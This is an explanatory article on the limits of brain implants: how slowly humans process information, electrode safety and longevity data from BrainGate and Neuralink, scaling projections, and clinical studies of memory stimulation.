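Paradromics also disagrees with Zheng and Meister about what implants are for. Zheng and Meister suggest that a computer could describe a scene aloud to a blind person, and that a paralysed person who can speak could direct a robot with a few words. Paradromics replies that a description of the Grand Canyon is no substitute for seeing it. That is a good reason to build implants that carry far more than 10 bits per second for people who have lost a sense or the use of their limbs. It does not support Musk's argument, and Paradromics acknowledges that the slowness of the mind seems to undermine the idea that only our input and output hold us back.

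A more serious gap is that nobody can measure a thought until the thinker does something with it. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that all the estimates come from people using ordinary bodies to do fixed tasks, so they might miss a faster inner stream of plans or meanings. The cube and the cards only partly solve this problem, because competitors have to memorise what they see in a form they can later reproduce.

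Zheng and Meister also consider whether people learn a great deal unconsciously. Their example is an experiment in which kittens grew up seeing only roughly vertical stripes. The kittens' visual cortex adapted, but learning that edges come in a 40-degree range instead of the full 180 takes only about two bits. This shows that one striking change in the brain can involve very little information, but it is much weaker evidence about complicated unconscious learning, such as how a child picks up the grammar of a language.

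### Getting information in

A faster link could mean faster input, faster output or faster thinking, and Musk's argument tends to treat them as one problem.

Input is the least promising of the three for a healthy person. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that people can get most of the benefits of an implant by using a computer outside the body with their eyes and hands, at far less risk and expense. He put the capacity of the retina at nearly 10 million bits per second, which is lower than Zheng and Meister's upper limit for the optic nerve but hundreds of thousands of times faster than anyone reads. The visual cortex is also very good at extracting meaning from what the eye sends it. Sending more data into the brain would not help people learn faster unless the parts that interpret it improved too, and Bostrom thought that upgrading all those parts would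 amount to building an AI.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn about the dangers of advanced AI, make a similar point in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Screens already carry information from the internet into the brain. To improve on reading, an implant would have to connect new knowledge to the beliefs and skills a person already has, and scientists do not know the "data format" in which the brain holds them. Yudkowsky and Soares think that this may be possible one day, but that present implants are far from achieving it.

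One argument for Musk's view is that the brain may have a lot of unused storage. Zheng and Meister calculate that even a person who took in information at a card champion's rate, day and night for 100 years, would acquire less than four gigabytes. They put the theoretical capacity of the brain's connections at about 50,000 gigabytes. If much of that space were free, a faster way to fill it could make people vastly more knowledgeable. But the brain may need most of it to store a much smaller amount of information robustly, and nobody knows how to write a fact directly into the brain.

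Skills would be even harder to load into a brain. Jiang gives the example of copying a pattern of brain activity from one pianist to another. The pattern would have to suit the second pianist's hands, muscles, senses and way of correcting mistakes, which the first pianist's brain has never dealt with. An implant might speed up learning by giving better feedback, but the learner would still have to practise.

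### Getting information out

Implants have helped most with output, such as typing and speech, and healthy people could gain something here too. An average typist produces about 4 bits per second and could in principle produce 10 or more. However, people who can speak can already reach that rate by dictating, and dictation software costs very little.

Suppose you ask an AI system a 20-word question and get a 300-word answer. An average person takes about 24 seconds to type the question and less than eight to say it. At the reading speeds on Zheng and Meister's list, reading the answer takes between half a minute and a minute. An implant that sent the question instantly would save a speaker less than eight seconds, and the speaker would still have to understand the answer and work out what to ask next.

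Output does not rise in proportion to the number of electrodes. Card's system takes more than seven million readings a second from its 256 electrodes and produces about five bits of text a second. Jiang argues that richer recordings are still useful because they help a decoder find a slow message among noisy signals. Once the decoder can do that, speed is increasingly limited by how fast people can decide what they want to say and, sometimes, check it before it is sent. A word may become active in someone's brain because they are considering it among several others, or because they have just read it. If the implant sent all of these words, it would transmit more information but less of what the person wanted to say.

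Software can make output seem faster by predicting the rest of a message. If you say two words and a program turns them into a polite letter, the letter may contain a thousand bits, but most of those bits came from the program.

### Thinking faster

With the implant, Card's participant communicated about eight times as fast as he had with an interpreter. This transformed his life, since he could talk to his family and do his job. The faster output let other people benefit from his existing ability to reason, but there is no reason to think it made him more intelligent than he had been before he fell ill.

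A bit rate is also a poor measure of the quality of thought. A mathematician may spend a week on a problem and then write one line containing perhaps 50 bits, as many as someone copying a shopping list produces in a few seconds. If 10 bits per second limits how quickly people can make choices, it limits brilliant and ordinary people alike, so something else must explain the differences between them.

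Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" this limit, though he added that nobody really knows why it exists. Jiang suggests that the body may help to set the brain's pace. As mammals evolved, their brains grew several thousandfold in volume, yet many brain rhythms kept much the same frequencies. One proposed reason is that muscles work at similar speeds in all mammals, and the brain has to stay in time with them. If so, planning and perception have evolved to run at the body's speed, and a faster connection to a computer would not speed them up. This is speculative, because similar rhythms do not show how quickly a brain could think if it had no body to control.

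Zheng and Meister put more weight on the fact that people can follow only one train of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time, although examining them all at once would be an enormous advantage. A chess program connected to a grandmaster's brain could examine millions of positions and send back the best move. The grandmaster would play better, but reading the move on a screen would also help, and in both cases the program would have done the extra thinking.

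## What limits the size and lifetime of brain implants

An implant that made people better at thinking would probably need far more electrodes than today's devices, in more parts of the brain, and would have to last for decades. Card's participant has 256 electrodes and Neuralink's implant has 1,024, all in one region of a cortex with about 16 billion neurons. Adding more is difficult because each electrode damages some tissue and uses some power, and all eventually wear out.

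### Surgery, bleeding and infection

To place electrodes inside the cortex, a surgeon opens the skull, cuts through the membrane beneath it and pushes the electrodes into tissue full of small blood vessels, which can tear and bleed into the brain. If a plug passes through the skin, as in many research implants, it gives bacteria a permanent way in.

The longest safety record comes from BrainGate, a series of American trials in paralysed people that began in 2004. Each participant had one or two arrays, each about 4 millimetres square with 96 electrodes. *Interim Safety Profile From the Feasibility Study of the BrainGate Neural Interface* (Rubin, Ajiboye and colleagues, 2023) reports 68 device-related problems among the first 14 participants, over a combined 33 years of use. About half were skin problems around the incision or the plug. Six of the 68 were serious, but none caused death or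 permanent disability, and nobody got an infection inside the skull.

Two participants, both with earlier head injuries, had seizures four days after surgery, and one of them had bled slightly on the surface of the brain. A third developed a blood clot in the lung because doctors had paused his blood thinners for the operation. A fourth had prolonged seizures 18 months after surgery, and doctors never found the cause.

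This is a good record, but 14 people are too few to reveal uncommon risks. If one patient in five got a brain infection, there would still be about a 4% chance that none of the 14 got one. For electrodes laid on the surface of the brain, *Advancing stroke rehabilitation* gives rates of 1–3% for infection, up to 4% for symptomatic bleeding, and below 1% for permanent neurological damage.

### Damaged tissue and fading signals

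A BrainGate electrode is a spike up to 1.5 millimetres long. If it is 80 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) wide at the base and tapers to a point, it takes up about 0.0025 cubic millimetres. Human cortex has roughly 30,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, so the electrode fills the space of about 75 neurons but records from a few at most.

An electrode pushes many of the neurons in its path aside without killing them, but according to *Invasive Brain–Computer Interface for Communication*, insertion can kill the ones it touches. The damage can continue afterwards because the brain moves slightly inside the skull while wires hold the electrodes in place, so they rub against the tissue. Over time, a scar about 100 micrometres thick can form around them. An electrode can usually pick out single neurons only within about that distance, so the scar can separate it from the cells it is meant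 to record.

In people, signals from implanted electrodes have usually faded slowly. *Long-term performance of intracortical microelectrode arrays in 14 BrainGate clinical trial participants* (Hahn, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analysed 20 arrays that had recorded for up to 7.6 years. On average, only 36% of electrodes detected spikes, but this share declined little, from 41% in the first three months to 34% in the last three. Arrays in monkeys have done worse. A few of the human arrays lost most of their signals within a year, one of them after the plug on the participant's head struck the headboard of a bed.

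The average array recorded for 2.8 years, so it lost about 2.5 percentage points a year. If that continued, it would detect no spikes after about another 14 years. This is a crude extrapolation, and decoders can still use weaker signals when clear spikes disappear. But a healthy 30-year-old might want an implant to work for 50 years, and nobody has tested one for even 25.

Electrodes also deteriorate. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, 2026) describes an examination of 980 electrodes that surgeons removed from three people after roughly three to six years. The examination found damage to the coatings, insulation and tips. A standard electrical test reflected the damage in one type of electrode but not consistently in others, so doctors cannot rely on it to tell how worn an implant is.

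Space also limits the size of implants. At BrainGate's spacing, a million electrodes would cover about 1,700 square centimetres. The whole human cortex has an area of about 2,000 square centimetres, and roughly two-thirds of it is hidden in folds. Larger implants will therefore need electrodes packed more tightly, or many electrodes at different depths along each wire.

### The threads that came out

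Neuralink's implant takes the second approach, with its electrodes spread along 64 threads, according to Fierce Biotech. The threads are thin and flexible so that they move with the brain and damage it less. A researcher interviewed by the University of Pennsylvania said that ordinary electrodes deteriorate quickly because they are too thick.

Flexible threads can slip out of the brain. In the weeks after Noland Arbaugh's operation, a number of his implant's threads retracted. Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* (2024) did not give the number, but Arbaugh put it at 85%, according to Popular Science's *85% of Neuralink implant wires are already detached, says patient*. That would have left about ten threads and 150 electrodes in place. His best daily cursor speed fell from about 8 bits per second to about 2.

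Arbaugh asked whether Neuralink could remove, repair or replace the implant, but its medical team preferred not to operate on his brain again. Instead, the engineers made the software more sensitive to the combined activity of groups of neurons, improved the decoder and redesigned the on-screen controls. His speed returned to about 8 bits per second, close to the roughly 10 that Neuralink's engineers reach with a mouse.

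For the second participant, the surgical team reduced the brain's movement during the operation and left a smaller gap between the implant and the brain. In a later *PRIME Study Progress Update*, Neuralink reported that it had seen no retraction in this participant.

Arbaugh's recovery also suggests that the lost electrodes had not been adding much. Hahn and colleagues found that decoding accuracy rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of electrodes, so each doubling adds about the same improvement. By that rule, losing 85% of the electrodes undoes fewer than three doublings, which better software can apparently make up for. It also follows that each electrode added to the same patch of cortex helps less than the one before. Hahn and colleagues estimate that with 1,024 electrodes, their best arrays would reach at least 70% of the quality of a healthy person's mouse movements, while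 some of the poorer arrays would need many orders of magnitude more.

### Heat and data

Heat harms brain tissue, so engineers generally try to keep an implant from warming its surroundings by more than one or two degrees Celsius. Suppose amplifying and processing the signal from one electrode takes 10 microwatts. A thousand electrodes would use 10 milliwatts, which is easy to manage. A million would use 10 watts, about half as much as the entire brain. Reducing that to a tenth of a watt would require electronics a hundred times more efficient.

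Wireless transmission is another limit. Researchers typically measure the voltage on each electrode 30,000 times a second. At 10 bits per measurement, 1,024 electrodes produce about 300 million bits a second, whereas low-power Bluetooth carries at most about 2 million. A wireless implant therefore has to discard most of its data before transmission, for example by reporting only when a spike occurs. Even if each electrode sent one bit per millisecond to show whether there had been a spike, a million electrodes would produce a billion bits a second. Detecting spikes on the chip also uses power, which generates heat.

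### Drift, replacement and abandonment

If an electrode shifts by a few hundredths of a millimetre, it may pick up different neurons, and the decoder will misread them. These changes are often gradual. In 8 of the 11 arrays that Hahn and colleagues could assess, the relationship between the signals and the intended movement stayed fairly similar over a month. Software running in the background can correct this much drift, as it did for Card's participant, who confirmed which sentences were right. An implant in an area used for reasoning would be harder to correct because there might be no confirmed sentence or on-screen target to compare its output with.

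Replacing an implant requires another operation. BrainGate surgeons removed arrays from five people, and in each case one of the brain's membranes had grown over the array. In one participant, removing the array also removed a piece of tissue about 5 millimetres across, including some cortex, though this had no noticeable effect. In another, the surgeon thought it unsafe to free the full length of two wires. Repeated upgrades could gradually damage the tissue that the next implant needs. Vance remarks that Arbaugh, as Neuralink's first recipient, by definition got the worst implant the company would ever make. Few people would have brain surgery every few years to get a newer model.

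A company may also stop supporting an implant that people still use. Second Sight, a Californian company, stopped producing its retinal implant in 2019, after more than 350 blind people had received one. Some were left with devices that nobody would repair. The loss can be severe for people who depend on their implant. Xing and colleagues describe a woman in the Netherlands whose implant was her only way to start a conversation for more than three years.

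### Why writing in is harder than reading out

A decoder can work while recording only a few of the neurons in an area, as long as their activity changes with what the person intends, and it can learn from examples what those changes mean. But a device that writes information into the brain has to produce a useful pattern of activity, and usually nobody knows what that pattern is. Electric current also spreads through the tissue and excites passing fibres as well as nearby cells, so a single electrode makes many scattered neurons fire together in a way they naturally wouldn't.

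Implants that produce sensations of touch have been tested in people the longest. In *Intracortical microstimulation in humans*, Xing and colleagues report on five people with spinal injuries who each had two electrode arrays in the hand area of the touch cortex for two to ten years. A pulse through one electrode typically feels like pressure or tingling in one part of the hand. The participants received more than 170 million pulses in total. On 53 occasions a sensation continued after the current stopped, once for about nine and a half minutes, but none of these sensations was painful. In the participant who had used the implants for ten years, the electrodes could still produce feelings of touch.

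However, the current needed to feel anything rose by an average of 3.67 microamps a year. At that rate, it would rise by about 37 microamps over ten years, and experiments usually allow a current of no more than about 100 microamps. The participants also received stimulation only in short, supervised sessions, which totaled 623 hours between them. An implant used all day would pass that total within six weeks.

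In the visual cortex, current produces phosphenes, or spots of light. Neighbouring electrodes can produce spots that overlap or merge, and the spots differ in size and brightness, so an electrode is not equivalent to a pixel. The spots are also unevenly spread across the visual field, because the visual cortex devotes much of its area to the centre of gaze and much of the map for the rest lies in a deep fold that is hard to reach. *Chronic stability of a neuroprosthesis comprising multiple adjacent Utah arrays in monkeys* reports that a 96-electrode array covers only about 3 degrees of the visual field, roughly two fingers' width at arm's length.

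Even well-placed phosphenes may not combine into a picture. In 2020, Michael Beauchamp and colleagues found that people could not readily recognise a letter when several electrodes on the visual cortex were active at once. They did much better when the researchers activated the electrodes one after another, as if tracing the letter on the cortex. Tracing takes time, however, and conveys only one outline at a time.

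Neuralink is developing a visual implant called Blindsight, which will send images from a camera to electrodes in the visual cortex, bypassing the eyes. Neurotech Reports describes its stimulation chip as having 1,680 channels, roughly enough for a 41-by-41 grid. If every channel produced one clean, evenly spaced dot, a picture with 20/400 sharpness, the World Health Organization's threshold for blindness, would be less than 14 degrees wide. That is about twice as wide as a picture of the same sharpness on the 400-point devices for the back and tongue.

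On 3 December 2026, Musk said that the first human operation to implant Neuralink's Blindsight device was imminent (zhangguanghua, 2026, *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon*). The article notes that the device's FDA "breakthrough" status speeds up its review but does not show that it is safe or effective. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page still lists the human trial as upcoming and mentions an implant in a blind cat named Kaya.

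Neuralink also hopes to help people who were born blind. That is much less certain, because some blind Braille readers felt touches on their fingers instead of seeing flashes of light when Ptito and colleagues stimulated their visual cortex through the skull.

### From a thousand sites to a million

Some proposals for extending the cortex would need at least a million connections. If the number of recording sites doubles every d years, growing from N₀ to N takes

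t = d × log₂(N / N₀)

Going from a thousand to a million is a thousandfold increase, or almost exactly ten doublings, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

Musacchio (2026), in *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later*, looks back at the best-known estimate of the doubling time, d. In 2011, Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording surveyed 56 studies going back to the 1950s and found that the largest number of neurons anyone could record at once had doubled about every 7.4 years. Stevenson later shortened this to 6 years, according to xcorr's *accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021). *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) analysed recordings made since 1990 and found a doubling time of 5.2 years for electrodes and only 1.6 years for imaging, in which a microscope records neurons lighting up as they become active.

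Counting from the end of 2026, these rates give very different dates:

| Rate of progress | Doubling time | Ten doublings | A million sites by about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes, original estimate | 7.4 years | 74 years | 2101 |
| Electrodes, Stevenson's update | 6 years | 60 years | 2087 |
| Electrodes, most recent estimate | 5.2 years | 52 years | 2079 |
| Implants, if they could match imaging | 1.6 years | 16 years | 2043 |

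The last row is the least realistic. Imaging has already recorded about a million neurons in mice, according to Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025). But it normally requires genetically modified neurons, a window in the skull and a microscope. *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (2021) adds that imaging sacrifices some speed, clarity or depth.

The electrode trend comes mostly from animal experiments, many of them short, so human implants could lag behind it. So far they have roughly kept pace. BrainGate's first participant had 96 electrodes in 2004, and Neuralink's first had 1,024 in 2024. That is one doubling every 5.9 years, though two devices are too few to establish a trend.

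Progress could also speed up. *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording* reported that electrode arrays could record about 250 neurons at once in 2013. Zanichelli and colleagues put the figure at several thousand in 2025, which is three or four doublings in 12 years. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* suggests that a concerted investment could beat this trend, especially for electrodes. I would therefore treat 2079 as the date if nothing unusual happens, not as a forecast.

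These dates apply only to reading from the brain, and they don't account for how useful the extra sites would be. If performance rises with the logarithm of the number of electrodes, each doubling adds the same improvement, so a thousandfold increase brings about ten equal steps, each taking about five years. A million electrodes spread over many areas could do better, because they would pick up new kinds of information instead of measuring the same intention more precisely.

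### Designs that avoid piercing the brain

In a trial described by Xing and colleagues, four people had Synchron's blood-vessel implant for a year. Scans showed no blocked veins, and all the side effects were mild. The participants took two anti-clotting drugs for the first three months, then aspirin for the rest of the year. In sheep, tissue grew over the device, so it might be difficult to remove. The implant's main drawback is that its signal lacks detail. The version in *Signal properties and stability of a chronically implanted endovascular brain computer interface* has 16 channels, each of which picks up the blurred activity of a large number of neurons through the vein wall.

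Thin films on the surface of the brain can carry many more electrodes. Two recent designs have 1,024, but surgeons have so far tested them only briefly during operations. Surface electrodes don't pierce the cortex, though most still require an opening in the skull. Xing and colleagues caution that the long-term risks of surface electrodes are different from those of penetrating ones, and not necessarily lower.

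The Dutch woman's implant was of this kind, with only a few electrodes. It worked for about seven years before she lost reliable control. *Longevity of a Brain-Computer Interface for Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* reports that the signal from her attempted hand movements had almost vanished by the eighth year, while the response to brushing her hand remained clear until she stopped using the implant at home. This suggests that the electrodes were still working and that her ALS had weakened the signals from her motor cortex.

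Ultrasound can reach deep into the brain without electrodes. It can detect changes in blood flow, but these follow the activity of neurons by a second or more, which is too slow for something like speech. Focused ultrasound can also influence neurons, but the affected spot is typically a few millimetres across and may contain hundreds of thousands of them. The skull also distorts the waves, so the clearest images require replacing a piece of bone with a material that lets sound through.

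The most ambitious alternative is to let living cells make the connections. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes a layer of neurons, grown outside the body, that sits on the cortex and sends fibres into it. Light can activate these cells, and a camera can detect which ones are active. In Neuralink's experiments, 11 mice learned within three days to control a tone using their grafted neurons. Sending information to the brain was harder. Only three of seven mice learned to respond to it, and they needed about three weeks of training.

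Science Corporation, founded by two of the patent's inventors, placed about 90,000 mouse neurons in tiny wells on a glass plate. After three weeks, about half the wells still held labelled neurons. Five of nine mice learned to signal when light activated the neurons. The company hopes to test a device in a person by early 2028.

If this works, it could greatly increase the number of connections without a wire for each one. But engineers would not control where the connections go. The grafted cells might also die, provoke an immune reaction or form connections that disturb nearby circuits, and fibres that have grown into the brain would be far harder to remove than a thread.

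### Approving implants for healthy people

Regulators weigh a device's risks against its benefits. A small chance of a brain haemorrhage may be worth taking for someone who cannot speak or move. Rubin and colleagues judge the balance favourable only for "appropriately selected individuals". A healthy person can already type and talk, so the same risk would bring them much less benefit.

Damage from an implant could also harm a healthy person more. In most BrainGate participants, the electrodes went into an area that could no longer move the hand, so a little damage there had almost no effect on them. The same damage could make a pianist clumsy, and an implant meant to improve reasoning would have to go into tissue the person already uses to reason.

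The necessary evidence would take a long time to collect. Even if no one came to serious harm, a trial would need about 3,000 participants to show with 95% confidence that the risk of such harm was below one in 1,000. Neuralink has implanted its device in just over 30 people. Silverman notes that a successful trial in people with ALS would not automatically give the company permission to sell the device, even to them.

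Healthy people accept surgical risks for cosmetic operations, so some would probably volunteer for a brain implant. In the United States, doctors may use an approved device for uses the FDA has not reviewed, although the manufacturer cannot legally advertise it for those uses. A few healthy people might therefore get implants soon after the first approval for patients, long before anyone knew whether the devices were safe enough for millions of people.

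## Implants that act on memory, and direct links between brains

Researchers have tried harder to improve memory with electrodes than any other part of thinking. Nearly all their volunteers are patients with severe epilepsy, whose doctors have temporarily implanted electrodes to find where their seizures begin. While in hospital, these volunteers take memory tests and let researchers stimulate their brains. This gives researchers access to parts of the brain that few surgeons would enter in a healthy person. However, the doctors chose the electrodes' positions to locate seizures, and epilepsy often affects memory.

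### A model that stands in for part of the hippocampus

The hippocampus, deep in the side of the brain, is essential for forming new memories of events. A group of its neurons called CA3 sends signals to another group called CA1, which passes them on to other areas. If this connection were damaged, a device might replace it by reading the signals in CA3, predicting how CA1 would normally respond, and stimulating CA1 to produce that response. Theodore Berger, Robert Hampson and colleagues at the University of Southern California and Wake Forest have spent more than two decades developing such a device, called a hippocampal prosthesis.

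They first record spikes from both groups while someone does a memory task, then fit a model that predicts when each CA1 neuron will fire. In the version described in *Memory Prosthesis*, a review, the model essentially adds up three things:

w = u + a + n

Here u is the combined effect of recent CA3 spikes, a is the after-effect of the CA1 neuron's own last spike, and n is random noise. The model predicts a spike whenever w passes a threshold. Two CA3 spikes arriving close together may have more or less than twice the effect of one, so u is not a simple sum. Once trained on trials that the person got right, the model can predict a CA1 pattern from live CA3 activity, and the device delivers that pattern to CA1 as small pulses of current.

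In an early test, researchers chemically blocked the connection in rats that had to remember something over a short delay. The rats succeeded less than half the time without the device and more than 90% of the time with it.

A cochlear implant takes its input from a microphone, and a speech implant sends its output to a computer. The hippocampal prosthesis takes its input from the brain and sends its output back to the brain, as *Extraction and restoration of hippocampal spatial memories with non-linear dynamical modeling* points out, so it has to translate one internal signal into another. An exocortex would have to do the same, so this prosthesis is the most similar device that exists.

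*Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (Hampson, Song and colleagues, 2018) reported the first human test. According to *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (Beck, 2018), eight patients saw a simple image and, after a brief delay, had to pick it out from four or five. They did 37% better with the model's pulses than at baseline. In a second test, they did 35% better at recognising photographs they had seen up to 75 minutes earlier. These gains are relative, so a rise in score from 50% to 68.5% would be a 37% improvement.

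Roeder, Riley and colleagues (2022), in *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients*, analysed data from 25 patients who memorised pictures and took a recognition test at least 15 minutes later. The researchers stimulated only while patients were memorising. On a third of trials, they used a stimulation pattern that one of two models had derived for the patient. On another third, they used either a random pattern or the pattern for a different type of picture, and on the rest they applied no current.

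| Patients | No stimulation | Model's pattern | Random or wrong pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impaired memory (12) | 61.9% correct | 75.5% | 56.4% |
| Normal memory (12) | 76.1% correct | 83.0% | 75.9% |

The last column suggests that the pattern matters, since current alone did not help. But one of the models used a separate code for each type of picture, and its code for buildings consistently made memory worse. Roeder and colleagues left out the building trials, arguing that the category was poorly defined because it included everything from churches to bridges. That may be true, but leaving out the category with the worst results improves the average.

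In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, Roeder, She and colleagues (2024) tested these fixed codes in 14 patients, 12 of whom had also been in the 2022 analysis. The picture types included buildings. Out of 67 combinations of patient and picture type, memory improved significantly in nine and worsened in five. Three patients improved overall and four got worse. Nearly all the gains were in people with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain. Each combination had only six or seven stimulated trials on average, so individual results are unreliable.

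Hampson said the 2018 experiment could "write in" a patient's own code for memory, which is a generous description. In the 2024 study, patients had at most 16 stimulation channels, and the current from each probably reached many neurons besides those the researchers had recorded. The pulses may only have helped the hippocampus store what the person was already looking at. None of these experiments gave anyone a memory of something they had not seen.

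### Stimulating at the right moment

A system developed by Michael Kahana's group at the University of Pennsylvania detects when the brain is storing information poorly and interrupts those moments with a burst of current. It does not try to reproduce the brain's own patterns.

In *Closed-loop stimulation of temporal cortex rescues functional networks and improves memory* (Ezzyat, Wanda and colleagues, 2018), 25 patients studied lists of 12 nouns, did arithmetic to stop them rehearsing, and then recalled as many words as they could. A program learned which patterns of brain activity tended to precede forgetting in each patient. In later sessions, it triggered half a second of stimulation whenever it estimated the chance of remembering a word at below 50%.

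Stimulating the lateral temporal cortex, on the outer side of the brain, made patients 15% more likely to recall a word than they were to recall a comparable word without stimulation. Stimulating other areas did not help. These patients normally remembered about 26% of the words, or three from a list of 12, so even if the gain had applied to every word, it would have added only about half a word per list. The program was also not very good at detecting when a patient was likely to forget a word. Given one word that a patient would remember and one that they would forget, it told them apart about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

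More recent work supports the importance of timing. In *Structural and Functional Connectivity Predict the Effects of Direct Brain Stimulation on Memory*, Zhang, Ezzyat and colleagues (2026) analysed 61 sessions with 50 patients. Recall improved by 12.4% when the current was timed to moments when the brain was storing memories poorly, but did not reliably improve when the timing was random. *Functional and anatomical connectivity predict brain stimulation’s mnemonic effects*, a study of 47 patients, found that timed stimulation helped specifically when the electrodes were near white matter, the bundles of fibres that connect distant parts of the brain.

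### When stimulation makes memory worse

*Direct Electrical Stimulation of the Human Entorhinal Region and Hippocampus Impairs Memory* (2016) followed up a report that stimulating the entorhinal region, the main gateway to the hippocampus, improved memory for places. It found instead that stimulating either the entorhinal region or the hippocampus at 50 pulses a second made patients worse at remembering both places and words. Goyal, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *Electrical Stimulation in Hippocampus and Entorhinal Cortex Impairs Spatial and Temporal Memory*, also found that stimulation impaired memory for where and when things had happened. *Electrical Stimulation Modulates High γ Activity and Human Memory Performance* compared stimulation of four brain regions in 22 patients and found that memory improved only when the lateral temporal cortex was stimulated.

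There are exceptions. In *Direct Stimulation of Human Hippocampus During Verbal Associative Encoding Enhances Subsequent Memory Recollection*, Jun, Kim and Chung (2019) found that stimulating the hippocampus helped patients remember word pairs. In *Theta-burst microstimulation in the human entorhinal area improves memory specificity*, stimulating the right entorhinal area improved memory for portraits, while stimulating the left had no effect. The effect may depend on the side of the brain, the rhythm of the pulses and the material to be remembered. But when small studies try many combinations of these, some will show an improvement by chance.

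Stimulation can also improve memory for only some kinds of things. In *Direct electrical stimulation of the human amygdala enhances recognition memory for objects* (Wahlstrom, Campbell and colleagues, 2026), eight patients looked at pictures of objects and scenes. After half of the pictures, they received a one-second burst of current to the amygdala, a structure that helps people remember emotional events. The next day they were better at recognising objects that had been followed by a burst, but the stimulation had not improved their memory for scenes. The patients felt no emotion from the current and could not reliably tell when it was on. Wahlstrom and colleagues think the amygdala gives some memories priority over others instead of strengthening them all. If so, stimulating it would be a poor way to improve memory in general.

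### Has anyone exceeded the healthy range?

None of these studies shows that an implant raised anyone's memory above the healthy range. Zhang and colleagues divided the patients who received timed stimulation by how well they remembered words without it. Those who recalled less than about 30% of the words improved by 21.5%, while the others improved by 2.8%, which could easily have been chance. Some of this difference may be a statistical illusion, because people who happen to do badly on one set of lists tend to do better on the next. But random stimulation did not produce the same pattern, so this effect probably does not explain all of the difference.

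The best evidence for a memory gain in people without memory problems comes from three of Roeder's patients, who had no history of head injury. Their average score rose from 69% without stimulation to 92% with the pattern predicted from live CA3 activity. However, all three had epilepsy, and their memory was considered normal only because a hospital assessment had found no deficit. The researchers did not give the test to healthy people, many of whom might have scored 92% without an implant.

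Researchers have tested magnetic stimulation, which needs no surgery, on healthy people. Badillo Goicoechea, Agres and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis suggests that TMS targeting the hippocampal network selectively improves episodic memory*, pooled studies of healthy people and patients and found that the stimulation improved memory for events but not other kinds of thinking. An average improvement in healthy people does not make their memory superhuman. Memory champions achieve far more without implants, using practice and mnemonic techniques.

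The implants closest to clinical use are for patients. Targeted stimulation improved word recall by an average of 19% in people with traumatic brain injury (Moser, *AI-guided Brain Stimulation Aids Memory in Traumatic Brain Injury*). Nia Therapeutics, which Kahana co-founded, is developing an implant for such patients. By March 2026, the device had received the FDA's breakthrough designation, and the company planned to apply for permission to run a human trial (Law, *Nia Therapeutics plans FIH memory loss implant trial after FDA green light*). An earlier prototype had undergone preliminary tests in sheep (*Biomarker-Guided Brain Stimulation for Memory Loss*). In August 2026, Penn Today's *A ‘breakthrough’ to restore memory* described Kahana and colleagues as closer than ever to a device for treating memory loss. *Advances in neuroprostheses* calls current approaches to memory implants "still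 largely exploratory".

Implants may also help with attention after an injury. In 2023, Nicholas Schiff and colleagues reported on five people with lasting problems from brain injuries who had received electrodes in the thalamus. On average, they became about a third faster at a test of drawing lines between numbers and letters in alternating order. The study was small and had no separate untreated group, and it too concerned the recovery of a lost ability.

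### What stimulation does to thinking in Parkinson's disease

People with Parkinson's disease provide a much longer record of how implants affect thinking. Deep brain stimulation sends continuous pulses to a structure below the cortex, often the subthalamic nucleus, to reduce tremor and stiffness. More than 100,000 people have had the surgery. Its best-documented cognitive side effect is a decline in verbal fluency, the ability to quickly list words, such as animals or words beginning with "s". In 2006, Thomas Parsons and colleagues pooled 28 studies with 612 patients and found a moderate decline in fluency and smaller declines in verbal memory and in executive functions such as planning. The disease itself or the insertion of the electrodes may have caused some of these declines.

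Stimulation can also change how people make decisions. Most people slow down when choosing between two options that seem almost equally good. In 2007, Michael Frank and colleagues found that patients did not slow down while their stimulators were on, and made such choices faster. Choosing faster can lead to worse decisions if the person needed the extra time to think.

### Rats and people with linked brains

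In 2013, Miguel Pais-Vieira, Miguel Nicolelis and colleagues linked the brains of pairs of rats. A light showed the first rat which of two levers to press. Electrodes recorded activity in that rat's motor cortex, and a computer converted it into electrical pulses delivered to the second rat's brain. The second rat, which could not see the light, chose the matching lever about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. At that accuracy, the link carried only about 0.06 bits of information per choice.

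The second rat had already learned to press one lever after many pulses and the other after few. The link indicated which lever to press but did not transfer the skill, although the review *Neurotechnologies for Human Cognitive Augmentation* describes the link as allowing the second rat to learn the first one's task.

*Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus* describes an experiment that came closer to sharing memory. Researchers recorded patterns associated with successful remembering in trained rats and delivered them to the hippocampus of rats that had never needed to remember anything over a delay. The recipients did better at the task. This suggests that rats' brains have something in common that a device can use, at least in one simple task that both groups had practised in some form.

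Experiments linking two human brains have mostly used EEG to read from one and magnetic pulses to stimulate the other. In *A Direct Brain-to-Brain Interface in Humans* (Rao, Stocco and colleagues, 2014), a sender watched a computer game and imagined moving a hand when it was time to fire a cannon. A magnetic pulse then made the receiver's hand twitch and press a touchpad. Accuracy ranged from 25% to 83% across the three pairs. The receivers could not see the game and did not choose to move their hands.

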